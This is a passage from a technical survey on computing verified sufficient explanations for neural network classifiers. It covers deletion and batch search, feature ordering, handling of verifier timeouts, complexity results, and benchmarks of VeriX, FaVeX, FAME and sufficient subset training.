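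These counterexamples show how the output could have been different, but not that a feature belongs to every explanation. If changing feature 4 alters the output only when feature 1 changes too, testing the features in a different order might keep feature 1 and free feature 4.

### Why the order matters

The order in which the algorithm tests features can greatly change the explanation. For the linear classifier with weights $(5, 3, 1, 1)$ and margin 2.2, testing $x_1$ first at $l_\infty$ radius 0.4 gives $\{x_2, x_3, x_4\}$, as in the earlier comparison of radii. Testing $x_1$ last gives $\{x_1\}$, because freeing the other three features can lower the score by only $0.4 \times (3 + 1 + 1) = 2$, which is less than the margin.

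The algorithm can reach any minimal set, including a smallest one, if it tests the features in the right order. If it first tests all the features outside that set, it frees them all and then has to keep the rest. Finding the best order is therefore as hard as finding a smallest set, so researchers use rules of thumb to choose the order.

Wu and colleagues rank features by sensitivity. They replace one feature at a time and measure how far the network's confidence in the predicted class falls:

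$$\text{sensitivity}(i) = s_c(\mathbf{x}) - s_c(\mathbf{x}')$$

where $\mathbf{x}'$ is the input with only feature $i$ replaced. The algorithm then tests the features from least to most sensitive, so it tries to free the least influential ones first. For traffic signs, they replace a pixel with zero. For handwritten digits, where most pixels are already zero, they reverse the brightness, turning black into white and white into black. The ranking needs only one extra run of the network per feature. For each of ten digit images, they compared the result with 100 random orders, and the sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller explanation.

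The ranking has weaknesses because the replacement values don't depend on the ball. Reversing a mid-grey pixel leaves it unchanged, so its sensitivity is zero however much it affects the output. The formula also keeps the sign of the change in score. If a feature has the value 0.5 and a weight of −5 in a linear classifier, setting it to zero raises the score by 2.5, so the feature ranks as very insensitive, even though raising it slightly would lower the score faster than changing any feature whose weight is smaller in magnitude.

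*Faster Verified Explanations* avoids both problems by using the verifier's bounds. For each feature, it computes a lower bound on the margin when only that feature moves within the ball, then tests the features with the highest bounds first. For a linear classifier with two classes, this means testing the features with the smallest absolute weights first. The result is a smallest set, since no other choice of the same number of free features has a lower total absolute weight. For networks, a smallest set isn't guaranteed, because features can interact.

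*FAME* raises the more basic objection that choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. Any order gives a sufficient set, but a poor one can make the explanation longer.

### Features that are harmless only on their own

Testing each feature separately would be faster because the tests could run in parallel, but freeing every feature that passes can leave a set that is not sufficient. In the two-input network above, let $\epsilon$ be 1. If only one feature moves, $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the output cannot change. Both features therefore pass the test. But if both move, the input can become $(2, 0)$, where the margin is −0.5 and the output is different, so the empty set left by freeing both features is not sufficient.

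The deletion algorithm avoids this mistake by testing $x_2$ while $x_1$ is already free. It then finds the counterexample and returns $\{x_2\}$.

*FAME* points out that the program can add several features to the explanation at once if each fails the test with the same set $B$ of free features, because freeing more features later cannot remove the counterexamples already found. The program can therefore run these tests in parallel, as long as it frees features only after testing them together.

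### Testing features in batches

One query can also test a batch of features. If the output cannot change when the batch varies along with the features already freed, the program frees the whole batch. If the output can change, binary search splits the batch in half and tests each half in turn, continuing down to single features if necessary. With a verifier that always reaches an answer, this gives the same explanation as the deletion algorithm.

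Binary search saves queries when the explanation is small. Testing 1,024 features one by one takes 1,024 queries, while binary search needs 21 if only one feature has to stay fixed and 2,047 if all of them do. For the nine features in Wu and colleagues' example, binary search would take 15 queries instead of nine, because batches containing any of the three kept features have to be split.

*Faster Verified Explanations* therefore combines the two methods. It uses binary search until a single feature fails, then tests the rest one at a time. Because the most harmless features come first in the order, large batches of harmless features are unlikely after the first failure. Working from left to right, this method would take 11 queries on the nine-feature example. It saves more queries when a long run of harmless features comes first.

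QuickXplain, a 2004 algorithm that Huang and Marques-Silva adapted, also splits the features in half, but it tests whether a group of fixed features is sufficient. It first checks that the empty set is not sufficient. Then it fixes the first half of the features and frees the second. If the first half is sufficient, it drops the second half. Otherwise, it searches the second half in the same way for the features needed in addition to the first half. Finally, it searches the first half with only the features kept from the second half fixed.

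For the linear classifier at radius 0.4, QuickXplain needs three queries. With no features fixed, the score can fall by 4, so the empty set is not sufficient. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ fixed, the score can fall by only 0.8, so the program removes $x_3$ and $x_4$ together. With only $x_1$ fixed, the score can fall by 2, so the program also removes $x_2$. The result is $\{x_1\}$, which the deletion algorithm would have needed four queries to find.

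QuickXplain tries to drop the last features first, so the most sensitive ones should come at the start of the list. If the verifier always reaches an answer, QuickXplain returns the same result as the deletion algorithm going through the list backwards, so it can only reduce the number of queries. For five features, the deletion algorithm always takes five queries, while QuickXplain can take up to nine, which is why Huang and Marques-Silva used deletion for their networks with five inputs.

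*FAME* reports that VeriX+, a 2024 successor to VeriX, uses a version of QuickXplain that can produce smaller explanations but takes longer because it verifies both halves of a set of features. Testing both halves could help because the program could free a harmless second half before it frees a harmful feature from the first.

### What happens when the verifier runs out of time

Some queries would take too long, so programs set a time limit. Wu and colleagues allowed 300 seconds per query. If every query for a 784-pixel image reached this limit, the run would take about 65 hours.

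If the verifier reaches its time limit without an answer, the program keeps the feature, as it does with any "unknown" result. The explanation stays sufficient but may not be minimal. The same applies if a program uses bound propagation without branch-and-bound and the bounds are inconclusive. If the program treated a timeout as a sign that no counterexample exists, the explanation would no longer be guaranteed to be sufficient.

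*Faster Verified Explanations* gives an example with nine features from a breast-cancer dataset. Checking the features in order, the verifier proves that 1 to 5 and 8 are harmless, finds a counterexample for 6, and times out on 7 and 9. The explanation is $\{6, 7, 9\}$, but only feature 6 has a counterexample showing that it cannot be dropped.

The paper also proposes a verifier-optimal robust explanation, which handles timeouts differently. A feature that times out still goes into the explanation, but its value may vary in all later tests, which makes counterexamples easier to find. In the example, the verifier now finds one for feature 8 and one for feature 9, so the explanation is $\{6, 7, 8, 9\}$. Feature 7 is marked "unknown", and the other three have counterexamples.

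These counterexamples are weaker evidence than the deletion algorithm's, because they may depend on changing feature 7, which is in the explanation. The first run proved that feature 8 can be free as long as 6, 7 and 9 are fixed, so the larger explanation contains a feature it doesn't need. That explanation also fails the paper's definition, which requires that the verifier cannot prove any further feature harmless when only that feature and the free ones change. A final pass that retests the kept features with the unknown ones fixed would free feature 8.

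### How hard the problem is

For an input with $n$ features, the deletion algorithm makes only $n$ queries, so most of the difficulty is in answering each one. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network.

When inputs are continuous, a counterexample could have values that are awkward to write down, so Bassan and colleagues instead specify which ReLU units are on and which are off. Fixing this pattern makes the network linear, and linear programming can then quickly determine whether the pattern contains a counterexample. Confirming that a set is sufficient is in coNP because it requires ruling out every pattern, and each one can be checked quickly.

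Finding a smallest set adds a further difficulty, because a minimal set can be much larger than the smallest one. Suppose a linear classifier has 784 features, one with weight 783 and the rest with weight 1. The margin is 783.5 and the $l_\infty$ radius is 1. If the algorithm frees the heavy feature first, it must keep all 783 others fixed, whereas if it tests that feature last, the explanation contains only that feature.

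The problem is now to decide whether there exists a set of at most $k$ features that, when fixed, keeps the output the same for every allowed input. Bassan and colleagues proved that this problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest in the class $\Sigma_2^P$, where "there exists" followed by "for every" is the typical form. Even with an instant verifier, a program would still have to search among the possible sets, and with 100 features there are about 17 trillion sets of ten.

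They also proved that, for any $c$ above 0, even finding a set at most $n^{1/2 - c}$ times as large as the smallest is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard. With 10,000 features and $c = 0.1$, that factor is about 40. The result describes how the difficulty grows with $n$ in the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a good approximation for a particular network. Bassan and colleagues note that such limits don't directly determine how long heuristic methods take in practice.

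### Finding a smallest set

La Malfa and colleagues compute smallest explanations for short texts with a method based on hitting sets, which Ignatiev and colleagues had used for unrestricted explanations. It relies on the fact that a sufficient set must fix at least one of the features that any counterexample changes. The program collects counterexamples and repeats three steps:

1. Find a smallest set $E$ that contains at least one changed feature from every counterexample found so far. At the start there are none, so $E$ is empty.
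2. Ask the verifier whether $E$ is sufficient. If it is, return $E$.
3. Otherwise, record which features the new counterexample changes, and return to step 1.

The first $E$ that passes is a smallest sufficient set, because every sufficient set must hit all the recorded counterexamples and no set smaller than $E$ does. The program can therefore stop without finding every possible counterexample. If words have different weights, it computes the hitting set with the lowest total weight instead of the smallest one.

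In the linear classifier at radius 0.4, suppose the first counterexample changes $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$ hit it, and the program happens to try $\{x_2\}$. This set is not sufficient, because the verifier finds a counterexample that changes $x_1$ and $x_3$. The only single-feature set that hits both counterexamples is $\{x_1\}$, and the verifier confirms that it is sufficient.

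That took three queries because each counterexample changed only two features, and counterexamples that change fewer features rule out more candidates. If each one had changed every free feature, the program might have tried $\{x_4\}$, $\{x_3\}$ and $\{x_2\}$ before reaching $\{x_1\}$, for a total of five queries including the one for the empty set.

La Malfa and colleagues found that the basic method often failed to finish when the ball or box was large, so they added an attack that searches for many counterexamples, each changing only a few words. The guarantee holds because every counterexample is real and the verifier still checks the final set. But in the worst case, the number of counterexamples needed can grow exponentially, and finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard.

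If the run is interrupted, the size of the latest $E$ is still a lower limit on the size of the smallest sufficient set, and the deletion algorithm gives an upper limit. For example, if the latest $E$ has eight features and the deletion algorithm returned eleven, the smallest sufficient set has between eight and eleven.

Their second method searches for the largest set of words that can be free. It considers one word at a time and explores two branches, one with the word free and one with it fixed. It abandons a branch when the verifier finds a counterexample, or when the remaining words could not make the free set larger than the best one found so far. The search can also take exponential time. La Malfa and colleagues report times for five short texts. The hitting-set method with attacks was faster on two of them, and the second method was faster on three.

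Some questions about explanations can be answered without a search. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if changing only protected words, such as people's names, can alter it. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every robust sufficient reason for it contains at least one protected word. A single query can check this by fixing all the other words and letting the protected ones vary.

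That is a narrower question than whether a protected feature appears in any minimal explanation. For the patient with three positive tests, B appears in a minimal explanation when the results can take any value, but changing B alone never alters the output. If B were the protected feature, the single query would therefore not reveal any bias.

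## How large a network can be explained this way?

In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues' method, which let the free features take any value, could explain networks with about 20 ReLU units. Limiting the test to an epsilon-ball let researchers use standard robustness verifiers, and the networks they could explain grew to hundreds of units.

VeriX is the early baseline for images. Wu and colleagues report that its explanations for MNIST's handwritten digits, at a radius of 5%, averaged 181 of 784 pixels and took an average of 175 seconds to compute. For GTSRB's traffic signs, at 0.5%, the averages were 357 of 1,024 pixels and 854 seconds. Both times work out to less than a second per pixel tested, which was possible because the networks were tiny. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, VeriX and its successor VeriX+ could compute minimal explanations only for networks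 with 20 to 60 ReLU units. With an incomplete verifier, VeriX found MNIST explanations faster, but they were larger and no longer guaranteed to be minimal.

The total time is the number of queries multiplied by the average time per query. Later methods reduce one of these, or return a weaker result when the verifier can't answer a query.

### Making fewer queries

VeriX+ (2024) combines binary search with a feature order based on the verifier's bounds. It ranks each feature by a lower bound on the predicted class's score and ignores the other classes. If changing a pixel lowers every class's score by the same amount, the predicted class cannot change, but VeriX+ still ranks the pixel as sensitive. FaVeX, the program presented in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, avoids this by using a margin-based order.

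The FaVeX experiments used versions of the earlier methods rebuilt with a single verifier, so the search strategies can be compared fairly. On a network with two hidden layers of ten ReLU units, binary search cut the average time from 183 to 65 seconds for MNIST and from 518 to 345 seconds for GTSRB. The order of the features had more effect on explanation size. On GTSRB, the average explanation had 737 features with VeriX's order, 357 with VeriX+'s and 352 with the better of FaVeX's two orders, so most of the reduction came from VeriX+.

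According to *FAME*, Izza and colleagues (2024) look for several counterexamples at once. This parallel testing helps most when many features have to stay fixed, because the program can accept all the counterexamples together but not all the proofs. On larger networks, their explanations are guaranteed to be sufficient but may not be minimal.

### Replacing the network with a smaller one

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) speed up each query by running it on a smaller, abstract network. The method merges units that behave alike in the region of interest and replaces their outputs with ranges.

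For example, suppose three units each output between 0.97 and 1 for every allowed input, and feed into a later unit with weights 2, −1 and 0.5. Their combined contribution lies between

$$2(0.97) - 1 + 0.5(0.97) = 1.425 \quad \text{and} \quad 2 - 0.97 + 0.5 = 1.53$$

The method deletes the three units and adds this range to the later unit's constant. The abstract network then outputs a range for each class that always contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, the fixed features are sufficient for the original network too.

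A failed proof is less informative because the ranges may be too wide, so the program takes a counterexample from the abstract network and runs it on the original. If the original network's output also changes, the feature must stay fixed. Otherwise the program restores some merged units and tries again. It starts with 10% of the units and adds another 10% each time, up to the full network.

The program tests features in the same order as the deletion algorithm and, if every query gets an answer, returns the same minimal explanation. But the proof of minimality assumes that a query on the full network always gets an answer. For networks with sigmoid units, whose activation function is a smooth curve instead of straight pieces, verifiers usually rely on bounds that can be inconclusive. A feature could then stay in the explanation without a counterexample to show that it is needed.

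Bassan and colleagues tested the method on an MNIST network with several layers of 200 sigmoid units and on convolutional networks for GTSRB and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Data | Radius | Average time, original network | Average time, with abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 208 seconds | 122 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 31 minutes | 20 minutes |
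| GTSRB | 0.01 | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours |

The abstraction roughly halved the time, but the radii are very small. Bassan and colleagues chose 0.001 for CIFAR-10 because the network was not very robust. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, one step on the usual 256-level scale is about 0.004, so a ball of radius 0.001 around an image contains no other image that an ordinary file could store.

The abstraction also gave smaller explanations when the program stopped at a time limit. On MNIST, they averaged 204 pixels instead of 409 after 100 seconds. On CIFAR-10, they had 308 pixels instead of 449 after 1,000 seconds. Keeping the network at 90% of its units throughout gave 311 pixels, so gradual refinement barely affected explanation size on CIFAR-10.

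The paper also states that refining the network always produces a subset of the previous explanation. This is true if the program starts from the previous explanation and only removes features, but not if it starts again with all features fixed. For example, a linear classifier has weights $(5, 3, 1, 1)$, margin 2.2 and $l_\infty$ radius 0.4, and the program tests the features from first to last. The exact classifier gives $\{x_2, x_3, x_4\}$. If an abstraction adds an uncertainty of 0.3 to the score, freeing $x_1$ could lower the score by 2.3, which exceeds the margin, so $x_1$ stays fixed. The program can then free $x_2$ and $x_3$ but not $x_4$, which gives $\{x_1, x_4\}$. This explanation is smaller than the exact classifier's, but neither set contains the other.

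Bassan and colleagues also tested whether explanations from Anchors are sufficient inside the small ball, which VeriX's comparison had not done. Only 25% passed on MNIST, 17% on GTSRB and 3% on CIFAR-10. SIS, another method based on sampling, did worse on all three. The comparison omits the sizes of these explanations, so they may have failed partly because they fixed fewer pixels.

### Reusing work between queries

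Consecutive queries often differ by just one free feature. One way FaVeX uses this is to save the cases into which branch-and-bound divided the last query. In the nine-feature breast-cancer example, the query with features 1 to 5 and 8 free ended with three cases, after splits on two ReLU units. The next query also frees feature 9 and starts from the same three cases, which together still cover every allowed input. FaVeX discards the saved cases when there are too many, because checking them all would take longer than starting again.

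Second, FaVeX reuses failed attacks. An attack that finds no counterexample still ends at the input where it came closest to changing the output. For the next query, FaVeX keeps the earlier features at that input's values and varies only the new one. This search covers only a small part of the ball, but it is fast and often finds a counterexample. If it doesn't, the verifier still examines the whole region, so the guarantee is unaffected.

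FaVeX also switches from batches to single features after the first individual failure. The table below shows the average time per explanation for networks with two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units as each technique is added. Each row keeps the techniques above it, except that binary search replaces testing one feature at a time.

| Method | MNIST, radius 0.2 | GTSRB, radius 0.1 | CIFAR-10, radius 2/255 |
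|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 243 s | 688 s | 468 s |
| Binary search | 146 s | 477 s | 198 s |
| Adding saved cases | not used | 275 s | 111 s |
| Adding the restricted attack | 58 s | 55 s | 25 s |
| Adding the switch to single features | 48 s | 30 s | 14 s |

FaVeX was about 3 times as fast as binary search on MNIST, 16 times on GTSRB and 14 times on CIFAR-10. Most of the speedup came from the restricted attack. Explanations averaged 83 features on MNIST, 287 on GTSRB and 204 on CIFAR-10, and these averages were nearly the same whichever method was used. On GTSRB they differed by up to 0.03 features, which suggests that a few queries ended without an answer. Explanations for these 100-unit networks are therefore probably minimal or nearly so.

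### When most of the pixels are undecided

The verifier rarely reaches an answer on much larger networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* tested the convolutional networks CNN-3, which has three layers and about 25,000 ReLU units, and CNN-7, which has seven layers and about 230,000. These counts are for 32-by-32-pixel images. The MNIST versions take smaller images and should have about a quarter fewer units.

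An ordinary explanation for CNN-7 on MNIST, at radius 0.25, took four hours and contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average, which is too many to show which parts of the digit mattered. The explanation is sufficient, but it could be far from minimal, because the verifier found no counterexamples and so the run didn't establish that any particular pixel was needed.

FaVeX instead uses the verifier-optimal explanation described earlier, which divides the pixels into those proved free, those with a counterexample, and those still undecided, which can vary in later tests.

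| Network and data | Type of explanation | Pixels in explanation | With a counterexample | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST, 0.25 | ordinary | 248 | 0 | 248 | 45 minutes |
| CNN-3, MNIST, 0.25 | three-way | 255 | 160 | 94 | 10 minutes |
| CNN-7, MNIST, 0.25 | ordinary | 452 | 0 | 452 | 4.0 hours |
| CNN-7, MNIST, 0.25 | three-way | 457 | 207 | 249 | 1.2 hours |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | ordinary | 731 | 0 | 731 | 7.1 hours |
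| CNN-7, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | three-way | 733 | 467 | 266 | 1.8 hours |

The figures are averages over ten images for CNN-3 and only three for CNN-7. The three-way explanations are slightly larger but much faster to compute, because finding a counterexample ends a query early. In one MNIST image, the pixels with counterexamples form a recognisable change to the digit, while the ordinary explanation covers much of the picture.

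It is less clear that these pixels are the important ones, because their counterexamples may depend on the undecided pixels, as in the nine-feature example. Hundreds of undecided pixels might be able to change the output by themselves, even if the attacks failed to find how. Almost any additional pixel could then have a counterexample.

The division also depends on the order of the tests. For CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, three orders gave explanations of 729 to 736 pixels, but the number of those pixels with a counterexample ranged from 467 to 522. With VeriX's original order, the explanation contained 945 pixels, of which 729 had a counterexample.

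Some of FaVeX's techniques also stop helping at this size. Reusing saved cases did not consistently speed up queries on either convolutional network, probably because one query's splits are less likely to be useful for the next when there are so many units to choose from. Binary search was usually slower than testing one feature at a time because the explanations are so large.

### Freeing many features at once

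*FAME* avoids the one-by-one search by calculating how much each feature could contribute to a change of class. A single pass of bound propagation gives a linear bound on how far each other class $i$ could catch up with the predicted class. Let $m_i$ be the predicted class's guaranteed lead at the original input, according to this bound, and $u_{ij}$ the most that feature $j$ can take from that lead. The program can free a whole set $B$ of features if

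$$\sum_{j \in B} u_{ij} < m_i \quad \text{for every other class } i$$

*FAME* calls this test a batch certificate. It adds up the most harm each feature could do, so it accounts for features that are harmful only together.

Finding the largest set that passes is a knapsack problem, in which each feature counts toward a separate limit for each class. With two classes, the program can add features in order, starting with the one that uses the smallest amount of the limit, until no more fit. With more classes, finding the best set is NP-hard, so *FAME* uses a greedy rule. It calculates the largest share of any class's limit that each feature would use, and picks the feature for which this share is smallest.

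In the paper's example, the budgets for two other classes are 10 and 20. Freeing the first feature uses 2 and 8 of these budgets, the second 7 and 4, and the third 3 and 3. The largest share of either budget that each feature uses is therefore 40%, 70% and 30%. The program starts with the smallest share, so it frees the third feature and then the first, which together use 5 and 11. Freeing the second feature too would bring the first class's total to 12, over its budget of 10, so that feature stays fixed. In a single round on four small networks, this greedy rule freed at most nine fewer features on average than an exact solver, and was 9 to 12 times as fast.

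The bounds depend on which features can move, but the program has not yet determined which those are. If it lets every feature move, the bounds may be so loose that $m_i$ is negative and no feature can be freed. *FAME* therefore lets at most $m$ features move at once and accepts a batch only if it has no more than $m$ features. It tries different values of $m$ and frees the largest batch it finds. It then recomputes the bounds, letting the freed features move together with at most $m$ others. These bounds are tighter, so the program may be able to free more features.

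When no more batches pass, the program tests the remaining features one at a time, still using only bounds. The resulting subset is sufficient, but a more precise verifier might remove more features. To get a minimal explanation, *FAME* uses attacks to find features that must stay and then runs VeriX+ with an exact verifier on the rest.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | *FAME*, bounds only | *FAME* followed by VeriX+ |
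|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 225 features, 9 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 122 features, 6 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 5 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 7 s | 322 features, 138 s |

The radius was 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB. On three of the four networks, the explanations from bounds alone were smaller than VeriX+'s minimal ones. This is possible because a minimal set need not be the smallest, and *FAME* chooses features by cost instead of following a fixed order. On the fully connected GTSRB network, *FAME*'s explanations were larger, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller.

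After the bounds had been used to remove features, the exact verifier removed only about nine more on the convolutional MNIST network and fewer than one on each of the others. This is weak evidence about large networks, where bounds are looser. The paper describes its test networks as medium to large, but the two fully connected ones have only 20 ReLU units each.

*FAME* was also tested on a larger network, ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 classifier with two residual blocks, in which shortcuts carry values past some of the layers. The layer sizes suggest roughly 6,000 ReLU units. VeriX+ with an exact verifier ran out of time or memory on this network. At radius 2/255, one round of *FAME* freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds, which tighten the bounds each time, freed 476 and took 32 minutes.

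The paper also reports that the full procedure, which adds the tests of single pixels, freed only 241 pixels on average. Those tests can only free more pixels, so the number should not have fallen. The paper doesn't explain why it did. The explanation averages either 548 or 783 pixels, both more than half the image. It is sufficient, but no exact verifier checked whether it is minimal.

### Networks with a simpler structure

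Another option is to choose a type of network that is easier to explain. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up their outputs:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

For a yes/no decision, a neural additive model outputs "yes" if the total is at least zero. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the smallest robust sufficient reason for such a model, not just a minimal one.

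In an $l_\infty$ ball, each feature can take its worst value independently of the others, so the largest possible drop in the total is the sum of the free features' largest individual drops. Freeing the features with the smallest drops first gives the largest possible free set, just as it does for a linear classifier.

Calculating each drop exactly would be slow, but the program only needs their order. A verifier narrows down each drop until the ranges no longer overlap. Suppose the total is 2 and four features have drops in these ranges:

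| Feature | Smallest possible drop | Largest possible drop |
|---|---|---|
| $x_4$ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| $x_2$ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| $x_3$ | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| $x_1$ | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Freeing $x_4$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ can lower the total by at most 1.8, so the output stays "yes". Freeing $x_1$ as well can lower it by at least 2.6, so the output can change. The smallest explanation is therefore $\{x_1\}$. With many features, a binary search finds this cut-off in a number of queries that grows logarithmically with the number of features. The queries that order the features take little time, because each involves one small network and they can run in parallel.

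The paper states its result for any $l_p$ norm, but the argument fails when features share the radius. Suppose the total is 1.1 and the ball uses the $l_2$ norm. Changing $x_1$ can lower the total by 1, but only at the edge of the ball. Changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ lowers it in proportion to the distance, by up to 0.9 each. Fixing $x_2$ is enough, because moving $x_1$ far enough to lower the total leaves almost none of the radius for $x_3$. Fixing $x_1$, which has the largest individual drop, is not enough, because $x_2$ and $x_3$ together can lower the total by $0.9\sqrt{2} \approx 1.27$. Sorting by individual drops would therefore miss the smallest explanation.

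Bassan and colleagues compared their method with the deletion algorithm on three datasets, one medical and two about credit.

| Dataset | Smallest explanation | Deletion, features in listed order | Deletion, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
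| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

On the breast-cancer data, the smallest explanations had a quarter as many features as the minimal ones and took much less time to compute. On CREDIT, ordering the features by sensitivity gave explanations of almost the smallest size. On FICO HELOC, the new method was slower than both versions of the deletion algorithm, but its explanations were much smaller.

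Replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples of each feature took only five to seven seconds. But just 31% of the resulting explanations on CREDIT and 25% on FICO HELOC were sufficient, even though sampling had to search only one feature at a time.

This structure prevents features from interacting. The earlier two-input network, whose score depends on the difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$, can't be written as a sum of separate functions of each. The same restriction makes additive models a poor fit for images, where the meaning of a pixel depends on its neighbours.

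### How much depends on the training?

The largest network with results here, CNN-7, came from certified training, which adjusts a network so that a verifier can prove its robustness around many images. This tightens the verifier's bounds and leaves fewer cases to check. A small network with ordinary training may therefore be harder to verify than a large one trained for verification, so the number of ReLU units can be a misleading measure of difficulty.

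| Network | ReLU units | Training | Radius on CIFAR-10 | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaVeX, fully connected | 100 | ordinary, with a penalty on large weights | 2/255 | minimal, if every query gets an answer |
| Abstraction, convolutional | over 32,000 | not reported; not very robust | 0.001 | minimal, if every query gets an answer |
| *FAME*, ResNet-2B | about 6,000 | adversarial, at radius 2/255 | 2/255 | sufficient only |
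| FaVeX, CNN-7 | about 230,000 | certified, at radius 2/255 | 16/255 | sufficient only |

For the network that was not very robust, the radius was about 63 times smaller than for CNN-7. This suggests that training matters a great deal, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the networks, verifiers and radii all differ. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* does not compare CNN-7 with an ordinarily trained version, and leaves the effect of training on explanations to future work.

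If certified training succeeds for an image, the classifier is locally robust there at the training radius, so the minimal explanation is empty. The FaVeX experiments used larger radii than the training did, with 0.25 instead of 0.2 on MNIST and 8/255 or 16/255 instead of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Explanations are more likely to contain some pixels beyond the training radius, but the verifier also leaves many more queries undecided.

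### The limit in practice

CNN-7 has about 17 million parameters. Explaining its output on one small image takes one to two hours on a GPU, even with the faster three-way method, and the resulting explanation isn't proved minimal. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* describes such networks as small compared with those used in many real applications. FaVeX also handles only networks made of ReLU units and linear layers, and according to the paper, extending it efficiently to other architectures would first require better verifiers.

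Larger images take longer to explain. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. At CNN-7's average of 6.4 seconds per pixel, explaining the classifier's output for one such photograph would take almost four days, even if the queries became no harder.

Grouping the pixels would reduce the number of queries. If the photograph were divided into 196 patches, with each patch fixed or freed as a whole, it would have fewer features than an MNIST digit. The explanation would be coarser but might be easier to read. Each query would still have to cover the whole network, with thousands of pixels varying at once.

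## Can training or adversarial attacks replace formal verification?

A network can also learn to produce its own explanations, which removes the search for a feature set. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* by Bassan and colleagues proposes this method, called sufficient subset training. The network returns a class and marks the features that should be sufficient for it. This takes a fraction of a second, even for a photograph that would take a verifier days, but it doesn't prove that the marked features are sufficient.

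### How the network learns to mark features

The network has two outputs that share the same hidden layers. The first gives a score for each class, as usual. The second, $\mathbf{e}(\mathbf{x})$, gives each feature a number between 0 and 1. The explanation contains the features whose number reaches a threshold $\tau$, which Bassan and colleagues set to 0.5:

$$A = \{i : e_i(\mathbf{x}) \ge \tau\}$$

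Each training step runs the network twice:

1. The first run, on the original input $\mathbf{x}$, gives the class $f(\mathbf{x})$ and the set $A$.
2. An attack holds the features in $A$ fixed and looks for values of the free features, within the epsilon-ball, that push the network towards a wrong answer.
3. The second run, on the attacked input, shows whether the network still returns $f(\mathbf{x})$.
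4. The training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce a combined loss.

The attack is projected gradient descent. It starts at a random point $\mathbf{z}^{(0)}$ in the ball and repeats the step

$$\mathbf{z}^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(\mathbf{z}^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_{\mathbf{z}}\, \text{CE}\big(s(\mathbf{x}_A; \mathbf{z}^{(k)}_{\bar A}),\, t\big)\right)\right)$$

Here $s$ denotes the class scores, $t$ is the correct label and $\alpha$ is the step size. The cross-entropy CE is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a class, so raising it for $t$ makes the correct label less likely. The projection $\Pi$ moves any feature that has left the ball back to its edge.

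The loss has three terms:

$$L = \underbrace{\text{CE}(s(\mathbf{x}), t)}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\, \underbrace{\text{CE}(s(\mathbf{x}_A; \mathbf{z}_{\bar A}), f(\mathbf{x}))}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \xi\, \underbrace{\|\mathbf{e}(\mathbf{x})\|_1}_{\text{size}}$$

The prediction term rewards correct answers, the faithfulness term rewards keeping the same output under attack, and the size term rewards marking few features. Without the size term, the network could be perfectly faithful by marking every feature. Bassan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and tuned $\xi$ for each dataset.

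The faithfulness term, as written, has little direct influence on which features the network marks. Changing $e_i$ from 0.7 to 0.71 leaves $A$ the same, so the term's gradient with respect to the marks is zero except at the threshold. Unless the code approximates this gradient, the term mainly trains the network to keep its output when the marked features are fixed. This is consistent with one of the paper's experiments, in which the explanations stayed at about 50% of the pixels when $\xi$ was close to zero. Bassan and colleagues attribute that result to marks that hardly moved from their random starting values.

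This does not make the explanations wrong, because they describe the network that training produces. But the method cannot explain a network that is already in use. Its owner would have to train a new one, which might be less accurate.

### Results on three image collections

Bassan and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers for MNIST, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, all with an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.12. They compared the marked sets with explanations from Anchors, SIS and a gradient-based image method they call gradient search. Size is the percentage of features in the explanation, and robust faithfulness is the percentage of test images for which the output stayed the same under attack.

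| Method | MNIST: size, faithfulness | CIFAR-10: size, faithfulness | ImageNet: size, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98%, 97.51% | 20.88%, 86.47% | 20.29%, 88.94% |
| SIS | 2.35%, 98.08% | 0.87%, 84.64% | 0.15%, 77.32% |
| Gradient search | 40.36%, 97.56% | 60.70%, 92.41% | 78.97%, 90.92% |
| Sufficient subset training | 1.42%, 99.28% | 12.99%, 90.43% | 0.46%, 80.88% |

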